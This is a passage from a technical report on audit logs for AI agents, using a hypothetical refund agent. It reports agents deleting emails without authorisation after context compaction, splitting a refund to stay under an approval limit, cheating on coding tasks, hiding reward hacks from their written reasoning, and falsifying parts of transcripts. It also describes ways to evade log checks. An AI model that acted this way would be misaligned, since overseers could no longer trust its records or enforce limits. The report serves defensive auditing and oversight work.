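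Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's case with an open-weight model. They ran 100 sessions, and the agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of them. After compaction, a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of them.

The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). A missing instruction is therefore a likely cause of a forbidden action, but an auditor can't treat it as proof, because in 47 sessions the agent lost the instruction and still deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. An investigator could run the same comparison on a real incident if the log kept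 the full input.

In a larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints that Wang and colleagues inserted. Most of the models were small, and many of the transcripts were separate conversations joined together. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Stronger models lose fewer instructions when they summarize. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 constraints and found that summaries dropped 19% of the constraints. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The last two groups contain most of the instructions that keep an agent safe.

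Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because the harness writes each summary from the previous one. Salle and colleagues also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so an operator should measure the loss for its own model. The agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain why they started.

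An operator may not notice any of this from the agent's results. In the same experiments, the two models with the largest context windows scored about as well however early the harness compacted their context, because they could reread their work from files. But a user's spoken or typed restrictions often exist only in the context. Compaction can also harm the work itself. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which starts from tasks that agents had already completed successfully, the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, finished only 68.5% of them after compaction.

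Shortening an agent's context can be safe if the constraints are kept. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents broke their constraints in none of the runs where the shortened context included them, and in 87% of the runs where it omitted them. The experiment gave every agent an opportunity to do something unsafe, so 87% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

One practical remedy is to store the constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a list, and add that list to the context after each compaction. This method preserved more than 90% of the constraints. An auditor can also compare the list with the summary. Shah and Kathrotia add that the harness should compile the list before any untrusted text enters the context, so that a malicious page cannot influence it. Fixed rules,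 such as the $100 approval limit, should be written in code so that summarization cannot remove them.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text can help an investigator, and it is written during the run, unlike the explanation that PocketOS's founder requested after the deletion. Suppose the refund agent again pays $70 twice after the harness blocks a $140 refund. If its reasoning before the first payment includes a plan to stay under the approval limit, the investigator has evidence that it split the refund to avoid the rule. From the payments alone, the investigator couldn't rule out an honest attempt to refund two items separately.

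Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless exclude reasoning from their log entry. Their reasons are the possible ban by providers, differences in its form between providers and model versions, and concerns about privacy and intellectual property. They don't cite a particular contract for the ban, so the retailer should check its own contract.

These objections favour storing the reasoning carefully more than banning its storage. The retailer can encrypt the reasoning in a separate store with restricted access and put only a fingerprint and a link in the audit log. It should save the reasoning as soon as it arrives, because some harnesses delete earlier reasoning to free space in the context. It should also record whether the provider returned the full reasoning, a summary or an encrypted block, because a summary may omit an important sentence and an investigator may be unable to decrypt an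 encrypted block.

Even the full text can omit what the investigator is looking for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The analysis concerns *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the training grades the work.

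*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

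The more often an agent's reasoning omits violations, the less an investigator can infer from its silence. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its reasoning never mentions a violation that did not happen. If the reasoning omits 11.2% of the violations, about 911 runs will have no violation mentioned in their reasoning, and 11 of those (1.2%) will contain one. If it omits 36.4%, the share rises to 3.9%. Both figures are below the 10% rate across all runs, so silence still makes a violation less likely, but the retailer does not know which omission rate applies to its model, or whether either does.

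Google's first figure also supports keeping the reasoning, since the model mentioned nearly nine in ten hacks at the start of training. Written reasoning may become less useful as models change. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The more a model works that way, the less an investigator can learn from its written reasoning.

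The retailer should therefore use the agent's reasoning to find leads and, when the other records agree with it, to support a conclusion about why the agent acted. To establish that the agent made a payment, checked for fraud or had a supervisor's approval, the retailer should use the payment service's response, the fraud check's result or the approval record, and not rely on reasoning alone. The investigator still has to check the agent's actions if the reasoning doesn't mention a violation.

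## Making the log hard to falsify

A log can contain every field an auditor needs and still be false, either because someone changed an entry after the software wrote it or because the software wrote something untrue. Cryptography can reveal later changes. To find out whether an entry was true when written, an auditor needs a second account of the same events from a source the harness does not control.

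An engineer might want to falsify the refund agent's log to hide a mistake, an intruder to hide a theft, and the retailer to keep an entry from a customer's lawyer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents themselves falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, all on a small scale.

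### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. A database administrator can give the logging software permission only to insert rows, and add a rule that blocks every update or deletion. This prevents accidental changes and stops most employees from tampering with the log. But the administrator can still remove the rule, edit an entry and put the rule back.

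A *hash chain* can reveal an edit to the log. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In the refund run described earlier, event 27 is the $140 payment, and event 28 contains event 27's fingerprint. If someone changes $140 to $40, event 27 no longer matches the fingerprint in event 28. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, also numbers its entries. Its checking software recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or changed content.

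However, nothing follows the last entry, so someone can remove it without breaking a link. More seriously, computing a hash requires no secret, so an administrator who edits event 27 can recompute every later fingerprint and produce a new chain with no breaks. As *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored somewhere the administrator cannot reach.

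### Changing keys and signatures

Much of the later work builds on Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, who combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. Their design has a logging machine that an attacker might one day take over, and a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally. Both machines start with the same key. For each entry, the logging machine:

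1. uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the chain so far;
2. hashes the key to produce the next one;
3. destroys the old key.

An attacker who takes over at 3 p.m. gets the 3 p.m. key but can't recover the 2 p.m. key needed to forge a 2 p.m. entry, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every later key and check the whole log.

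Schneier and Kelsey identified two limits that apply to all later designs. No method protects entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires hardware such as a write-once disc or a printer. Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason in the 1980s.

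Another drawback is that anyone who checks these authentication codes needs the secret key, and could use it to forge entries. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that this prevents public auditing. A *digital signature* solves the problem because the retailer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Signed logs therefore rank highest on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale. But a signature does not stop the retailer from rewriting its own log and signing the new version. An outsider can expose this only if they have kept a copy of something the retailer signed earlier.

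### Proving that one entry is in the log

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow, because the auditor has to process every entry between it and a fingerprint they trust. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. Their design uses a *Merkle tree* and needed only 3 KB. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until one, the *root*, is left.

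The tree below covers events 25 to 32 of the refund run. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end before hashing them.

| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Root | M = H(N1 ‖ N2) |
| Groups of four | N1 = H(P1 ‖ P2), N2 = H(P3 ‖ P4) |
| Pairs | P1 = H(h25 ‖ h26), P2 = H(h27 ‖ h28), P3 = H(h29 ‖ h30), P4 = H(h31 ‖ h32) |
| Events | h25, h26, h27, h28, h29, h30, h31, h32 |

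Suppose a customer's lawyer already has the root M and wants proof that the payment, event 27, is in the log. The retailer sends her the entry and three fingerprints: h28, P1 and N2. This is an *inclusion proof*, and she checks it in four steps:

1. She hashes the entry to get h27.
2. She combines h27 with h28 to get P2.
3. She combines P1 with P2 to get N1.
4. She combines N1 with N2 and compares the result with M.

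If the two match, the entry was in the log when the retailer computed M, and it has not changed since. The lawyer receives 96 bytes of fingerprints and does not see the content of the other seven events. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the retailer would need 19 fingerprints (608 bytes) for a day's 400,000 events and 28 (896 bytes) for a year's 146 million.

Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor keeps Monday's root. On Tuesday the retailer sends enough fingerprints to rebuild both Monday's root and Tuesday's. If both match, Tuesday's log still contains everything from Monday, unchanged. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, while the refund agent produces about five. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to request these proofs, because tampering goes unnoticed in a log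 that nobody audits.

### Linking and publishing the roots

The Agent Flight Recorder, whose eight fields the retailer's log entries use, builds a separate Merkle tree for each batch of events, called an *epoch*. It then links the epochs with this formula:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

The recorder computes the linked root for epoch *t* by joining that epoch's Merkle root to the previous linked root and hashing the result. The first epoch has no predecessor, so the recorder uses 32 zero bytes instead. If the retailer deletes a whole afternoon's epoch, an auditor can't recompute the next linked root, so they can see that something is missing.

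The retailer could still create a *fork* by keeping two complete logs, one with the blocked refund attempt and one without, and showing each to a different auditor. Both logs would pass every check described so far. To prevent this, the retailer must *anchor* each root by sending it to an outside party immediately after computing it, which commits the retailer to one version.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten different positions.

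| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, and the Merkle trees caught those. However, the chain could reveal an edit only because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later fingerprints. A competent administrator would rebuild both the chain and the trees, and only the published roots would then expose the change. Publishing the roots is therefore the most important layer if the retailer is worried about insiders.

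All this protection adds little overhead. The median added time was about 48 microseconds per event, and each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. For the refund agent, that is about 19 seconds of added computing and 205 MB of log storage a day.

Someone who takes over the system can still rewrite anything logged since the last published root. If the retailer publishes once an hour, up to an hour of refunds is exposed. Publishing after every 100 events reduces that to about 22 seconds, or two or three runs.

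### Choosing where to publish

The retailer has four main options. Running its own append-only log is not one of them because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an auditor would still have to trust the operator.

| Where the root goes | Whom an auditor must trust | When it suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage | Internal audits |
| Timestamping service | The service | Disputes between parties that agreed on the service in advance |
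| Transparency log | The log's operator and the outsiders who check it | Disputes between organisations that already use the same log |
| Public blockchain | The network that maintains the blockchain | Disputes between parties that never agreed on an intermediary |

*Write-once storage* includes cloud storage that prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. It works best if the people who can edit the log have no control over the storage account.

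A *timestamping service* receives a root, but not the log itself, and returns a signed statement of the time. Since it will stamp any root, the retailer could obtain stamps for two versions of a log and later produce the more convenient one. The other party should therefore receive a copy of each stamp when the service issues it.

A *transparency log* is a public, append-only Merkle tree. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents' actions. Under a newer proposal, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), outside parties check and sign each log, and some may keep full copies. A transparency log for agents would need similar outside parties, since the retailer could fork a log that nobody else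 watches.

A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour it for disputes between companies because the companies don't have to agree on an intermediary. The companies still have to agree on which account publishes the retailer's roots. The blockchain stores only the roots, so if the retailer loses the entries, the roots prove that a log existed but can't restore its content.

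The cost depends on the network. Using processing fees from a test network and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated about $6.89 per root on the Ethereum blockchain and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one root per 100 events, the retailer would pay about $27,500 a day on Ethereum and $9 on the cheaper network. They did not build any of the alternatives, so they argue for blockchains by analyzing whom an auditor must trust under each method.

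For ordinary refund disputes, the retailer probably needs only write-once storage and a timestamp that it copies to its external auditor. A blockchain makes more sense if its agent regularly deals with agents from companies it has no contract with.

### Records that were false from the start

None of these methods can verify that an entry was true when the software wrote it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs". In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

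They also had a language model check whether any of sixteen open-source agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. The model, which had to cite specific lines of code, found none that did. Three frameworks kept an append-only log but wrote it themselves, and the other thirteen had no such log. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. The study excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly inactive.

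Records can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had made, and 19 of the records were missing at least one. SWE-agent had discarded most of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and most of the rest because they contained an argument it does not accept.

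An auditor may need to know about rejected calls, such as the refund agent's blocked attempt to pay $140, even though they do no damage.

Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful reading can reveal a false record, using 115 records of coding runs. They copied each record and removed, rewrote or added one message in the copy. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged whether each record had been altered. No person saw both versions of the same record.

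| Reader | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined the alterations until another model could not reliably identify them when shown both versions side by side, so readers would probably catch more of the changes if the forger were less careful. The human readers were volunteers from the researchers' circle, not professional auditors.

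Even the best of these results would be of little use to the retailer. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 daily records were false. At Claude's rates, a reader would flag 49 of the false records and 495 of the true ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

Missing messages were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude marked 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek marked 8 of the 14 as unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models were much better at catching the invented statement about the tests. Claude caught it every time, and DeepSeek caught it in 11 of 14 cases. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it repeated the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

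From the records, the models still correctly named the code fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether each passage rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### Keeping an independent record

An *independent record* is a second account of a run, written by a process that the harness does not control. Dai and colleagues capture it where the harness calls a model and where it acts on its environment, because every harness has to do both.

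At the model boundary, all traffic passes through a separate program that stores every request and reply. At the environment boundary, another program records each process that starts, each file that changes and each process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded. The harness cannot add to what either program records. The researchers also hash-chained this independent record and had a public service timestamp it, which protects it against later changes.

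Software then compares the two accounts in both directions:

- If the independent record contains a message that the harness's record lacks, the harness left it out.
- If the harness's record contains a message that the independent record lacks, the harness invented or changed it.

Each harness stores its record in its own format, so the software needs 15 to 26 lines of code per format to split the record into messages. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that the harness itself may legitimately write, such as a notice that the run has ended.

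The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a harder test, the researchers used 115 altered records from runs they had not used when writing the rules. The software checked them one at a time, without seeing the originals, and detected 109: 38 of 43 invented messages, all 28 rewritten ones and 43 of 44 omissions. It wrongly flagged one of the 115 clean records as containing invented text, but the researchers had written some of the exemptions after seeing these records. With only the exemptions they had listed beforehand, it would have flagged 37.

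They therefore fixed all the rules in advance and collected 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. This time the software detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls.

The same rules later detected 52 of 56 alterations in records from two more harnesses, and again flagged no genuine text as invented in any of 56 clean records. One of those harnesses, cline, shortens long files in its records, and the software reported this as an omission in six clean records.

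Finding no false alarms for invented text in 140 clean records is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. At 10,000 runs a day, that would mean up to about 200 false alarms a day to investigate, so the retailer should first measure the rate on its own agent.

An independent record requires modest extra storage and time. It has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's record, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space because it kept repeated copies. Passing the traffic through a separate program added about a millisecond to each call to the model.

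### Ways around the independent record

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the full rules and asked it to add invented messages that the software would miss. The software caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the model had ever produced that text. The researchers fixed this by letting each genuine message account for only one entry. The stricter version caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

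A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of failing tests to show a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The model traffic therefore matched the harness's record. The exit codes at the environment boundary still showed that the tests had failed in all 11 runs where the output was changed.

Some gaps remain. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the independent record contains only its exit code, not its text. The software doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. The researchers tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so detection rates may differ for an agent that runs all day or works mainly with emails and payments.

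The design's most important limit is that it assumes an honest operator. If the retailer runs both the harness and the independent record, it can falsify both. Someone else's copy can reveal this. The model's provider had kept its own copy of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the independent record exactly. However, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls for the two harnesses that the researchers added later. A provider's copies also cover only the conversation with the model, not what happened in the environment.

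### Checking refunds against outside records

The retailer can use the payment provider's list of refunds to check its log for false entries as well as to measure the log's coverage, because the provider keeps that list independently. If the log contains a refund that the provider never made, either the payment failed or the entry is false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows how to use such records to test a company's claims. In its invented example, a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The paper first restates this in a form an auditor can check: in March, every external email with an attachment had prior approval from a signed-in person for that recipient and that file. Three separate systems hold the evidence. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

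For one email, all three records agree. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. For a second email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email was approved.

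If a firm claims that its agent sends only approved emails, a single unapproved email disproves the claim. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because an auditor has to show that the records cover every email the agent sent and that each one was approved. A hash chain protects only the entries that were logged, so it can't show that the records are complete.

The retailer could test its own rule in the same way, by taking every refund above $100 from the payment provider's list and looking for an earlier approval of that payment in a system that the agent cannot write to. This check covers only refunds that go through the provider. If the agent could also issue gift cards through another service, the retailer would need that service's records too.

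## Setting the amount of detail and the retention period

Storing every prompt, web page and screenshot from all 10,000 daily runs indefinitely would slow the agent, fill storage, make searches more expensive and give people or models more to read. Unless the agent works from screenshots, the retailer would pay far more to have its log read than to store it.

### Delay per action

Published measurements of logging overhead cover different amounts of work. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the creation of a protected log entry, as did Shah and Kathrotia. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed a similar step both in memory and in a working product that writes to a database. Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues tested, and the control layer in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) also decide whether each tool call may run.

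| Source | Median delay | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per event | Structuring, hashing and storing the entry |
| Shah and Kathrotia | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per transfer | Hash-chained record and simple checks, but no model call |
| *Persona-Execution Separation*, in memory | 39 to 56 microseconds per write | Hash-chained audit write |
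| *Persona-Execution Separation*, working product | 6.34 milliseconds per write | Audit write to a database |
| Nian and colleagues (Aegis) | 8.3 milliseconds per tool call | Extracting the arguments, a network round trip, scanning for risks and applying the policy |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 milliseconds per proposed action | Policy and consistency checks, plus 1.2 milliseconds to hash and write the entry |

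Hashing accounts for most of the delay in Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, where the same structured entry took 6 microseconds without a hash chain and 48 with one. But even 48 microseconds is far less than the milliseconds that a database write or a policy check takes. In *Persona-Execution Separation*, the database write took over 100 times as long as the write in memory, though the database figure comes from only 20 writes.

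Suppose a refund run has five tool calls and 40 events, and the harness waits for a database write at each event. The writes add about a quarter of a second and Aegis adds 0.04 seconds. Nian and colleagues put a single model call at 1 to 30 seconds, so customers are unlikely to notice the added delay. The harness could save time by writing some entries in the background, but it would still have to wait for the entry that must precede a payment.

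False alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the refund agent's 50,000 daily calls would produce 600 false alarms, which would take a supervisor 20 hours a day to review at two minutes each. The test calls were mostly generic operations such as database queries and file reads, so the retailer should measure the rate on its own traffic before it turns on blocking.

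Checks that require a model are slower because each adds a model call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests a quick check for calls that are demonstrably low-risk and a full evaluation for new or riskier ones. It warns against switching off checks for low-stakes calls altogether, since an attacker could exploit the gap. For the same reason, the harness should log every call and vary only how much of each call's content it keeps.

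### Storage for six months

Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. At that average, the refund agent's 400,000 daily events would produce about 210 MB of metadata. The *payloads* (the full prompts, tool results and emails) take up more space. The table below assumes 400 KB of text per run.

It also estimates the cost of storing screenshots, in case the agent has to use sellers' websites instead of connecting directly to their systems. It assumes 20 MB per run, or half a megabyte for each of the 40 events. That fits Shah and Kathrotia's estimate that screenshots for a thousand transfers take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

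| | Per day | After six months | Monthly bill at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 210 MB | 38 GB | $0.88 |
| Text payloads | 4 GB | 732 GB | $17 |
| Screenshots | 200 GB | 36.6 TB | $842 |

The bills are based on a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for standard storage in recent years. Extra copies and an independent record would raise the bills, but even a tenfold increase would keep the metadata under $9 a month. The retailer therefore has no financial reason to omit approvals, policy versions or blocked attempts from the log.

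Screenshots are harder to cut back on than command output, because a harness can often run a command again but can't return to a web page as it looked at the time. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions or only the changes between images. Cropping may remove the cause of an agent's mistake, such as a pop-up elsewhere on the screen. The retailer should keep whole screens for payments and crop the rest.

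### Searching and reading

Services that make logs searchable often charge for each gigabyte they take in. At an assumed 50 cents per gigabyte, indexing the metadata would cost about $3 a month and indexing the payload text about $60. The retailer can index only the metadata and keep the payloads in cheaper storage, with a link from each entry. An investigator can then search by order number, amount or outcome and open only the payloads that match.

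Reading logs costs far more than storing them. At about four characters per token, 400 KB of text is 100,000 tokens, so a model that read every run in full would process a billion tokens a day. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,000 a day, while storing six months of the same text costs $17 a month. A human reviewer who spent ten minutes on each run would need nearly 17 hours to check just 1% of a day's runs.

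A model may also miss the errors it is meant to find. Shah and Kathrotia cite TRAIL, a set of agent traces in which people had marked the errors, where long-context models were poor at locating them.

Adding a few small metadata fields reduces how much reviewers have to read. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed existing agent records through software that checks sequences of actions against rules. The software caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. At that rate, the refund agent would trigger up to 2,930 false alarms a day.

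Cutting payloads too far makes failures harder to investigate. Judges tracing security flaws in agents' code to their origin agreed least when the record kept only the final version of the file. Investigators also need the intermediate results.

### Which runs to keep in full

Many operators keep a random sample of their traces, which works well for measuring how often something happens. A 1% sample gives the retailer about 3,000 full runs a month. If the agent misreads the returns policy in 2% of runs, the estimate from the sample will usually fall between 1.5% and 2.5%.

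Random sampling is nearly useless for disputes. When a customer complains about a particular refund, the sample has only a 1% chance of containing the payload of that run. If 20 customers complain in a month, it has about an 18% chance of containing even one of their runs.

The retailer could instead keep every run that contains a payment, a denial, an error or a change of mode. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 daily runs contain a payment and another 500 contain one of the other three.

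| Method | Full runs kept per day | Text per day | Chance of having a given disputed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 4 GB | 100% |
| 1% random sample | 100 | 40 MB | 1% |
| Rules | 3,500 | 1.4 GB | 100% |
| Rules, plus 1% of the other runs | 3,565 | 1.43 GB | 100% |

These rules still have gaps. If the model wrongly tells a customer that she isn't eligible for a refund, the run may contain no payment, error or formal denial. The retailer should also keep any run in which a customer asked for a refund and didn't get one.

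The rules would also discard the record of how the five-step failure described earlier began. In that failure, the agent saved a false claim from a seller's page and paid a refund because of it the next day. The first run contained no payment, so the rules also need to retain the record of any run that writes to memory.

The harness can apply the rules only when a run ends, because a run that finishes with a $140 payment may begin as an ordinary lookup. If it holds the payloads in memory until then, a crash will destroy the evidence of its cause. It is safer to write everything to storage immediately and later delete what the rules don't require.

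The retailer can afford to keep all the text at first. The rules save more on screenshots, where keeping them for 3,500 runs a day instead of 10,000 would cut the monthly bill from $842 to about $295. Random sampling is still useful for choosing which runs to read.

### Detail by consequence and reversibility

The harness should keep more detail about actions that could do more harm or are harder to undo. The retailer could apply this with the following scheme, which assumes that customers can bring a claim for up to two years. The retailer's lawyers would need to confirm that period.

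| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Content to keep | Keep content for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | All text | 30 days |
| Edit an order note or save a memory | Yes, if it has the old version | All text, including the old and new versions | 90 days, or as long as the memory exists |
| Email a customer, refuse a refund or pay up to $100 | Only partly, with a correction or a request for the money back | All text and the screens just before the action | Two years |
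| Pay more than $100, delete data or change a permission | Often not | All text and screens, and an independent record | Two years, or until any dispute ends |

A run should follow the strictest row that applies to any of its actions, because the reason for a payment may be in an earlier lookup. The harness has to choose the row based on the tool and its arguments. If the model chose, an instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to treat a deletion as routine. As with the approval rule, the $100 threshold should apply to the total for each order.

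The retailer should keep the metadata for every action for the full two years. At the assumed price, storing two years of metadata would cost about $3.50 a month.

General guidance on retention is looser. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. These ranges are a sensible starting point, but the upper end is expensive for images. Storing seven years of the refund agent's screenshots would cost about $11,750 a month, compared with about $235 for seven years of text.

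The text of lookups contains customers' personal data, and data protection law limits how long the retailer may keep it. This is a better reason to delete the text after 30 days than storage costs, which would not justify deletion alone.

Deleting a payload need not break the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chained entries contain fingerprints of the content and the decisions, while the encrypted payload sits outside the hash. After the retention period, the software clears the payload, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. An auditor can still verify that the agent made the request and what the system decided. The deletion software also needs a list of open disputes, or it may erase evidence during an investigation.

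### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for logs from systems it classes as high-risk. Its duties fall on *providers* and *deployers*. According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use would normally be both.

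Article 12 concerns the system's design. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
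- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists required details only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article specifies no fields and does not mention prompts or hash chains. A log that kept only 1% of events would be hard to reconcile with the article's purposes, since it would miss most situations that present a risk.

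Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

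AWS's 30 to 90 days for operational logs would therefore be too short for a high-risk system's automatic logs. The words "under their control" also matter when a supplier hosts the agent and the retailer can only view a dashboard. The supplier may then hold most of the log, so the retailer's contract should give it a right to copies.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

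| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment leaves the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. A system on the market or in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change significantly.

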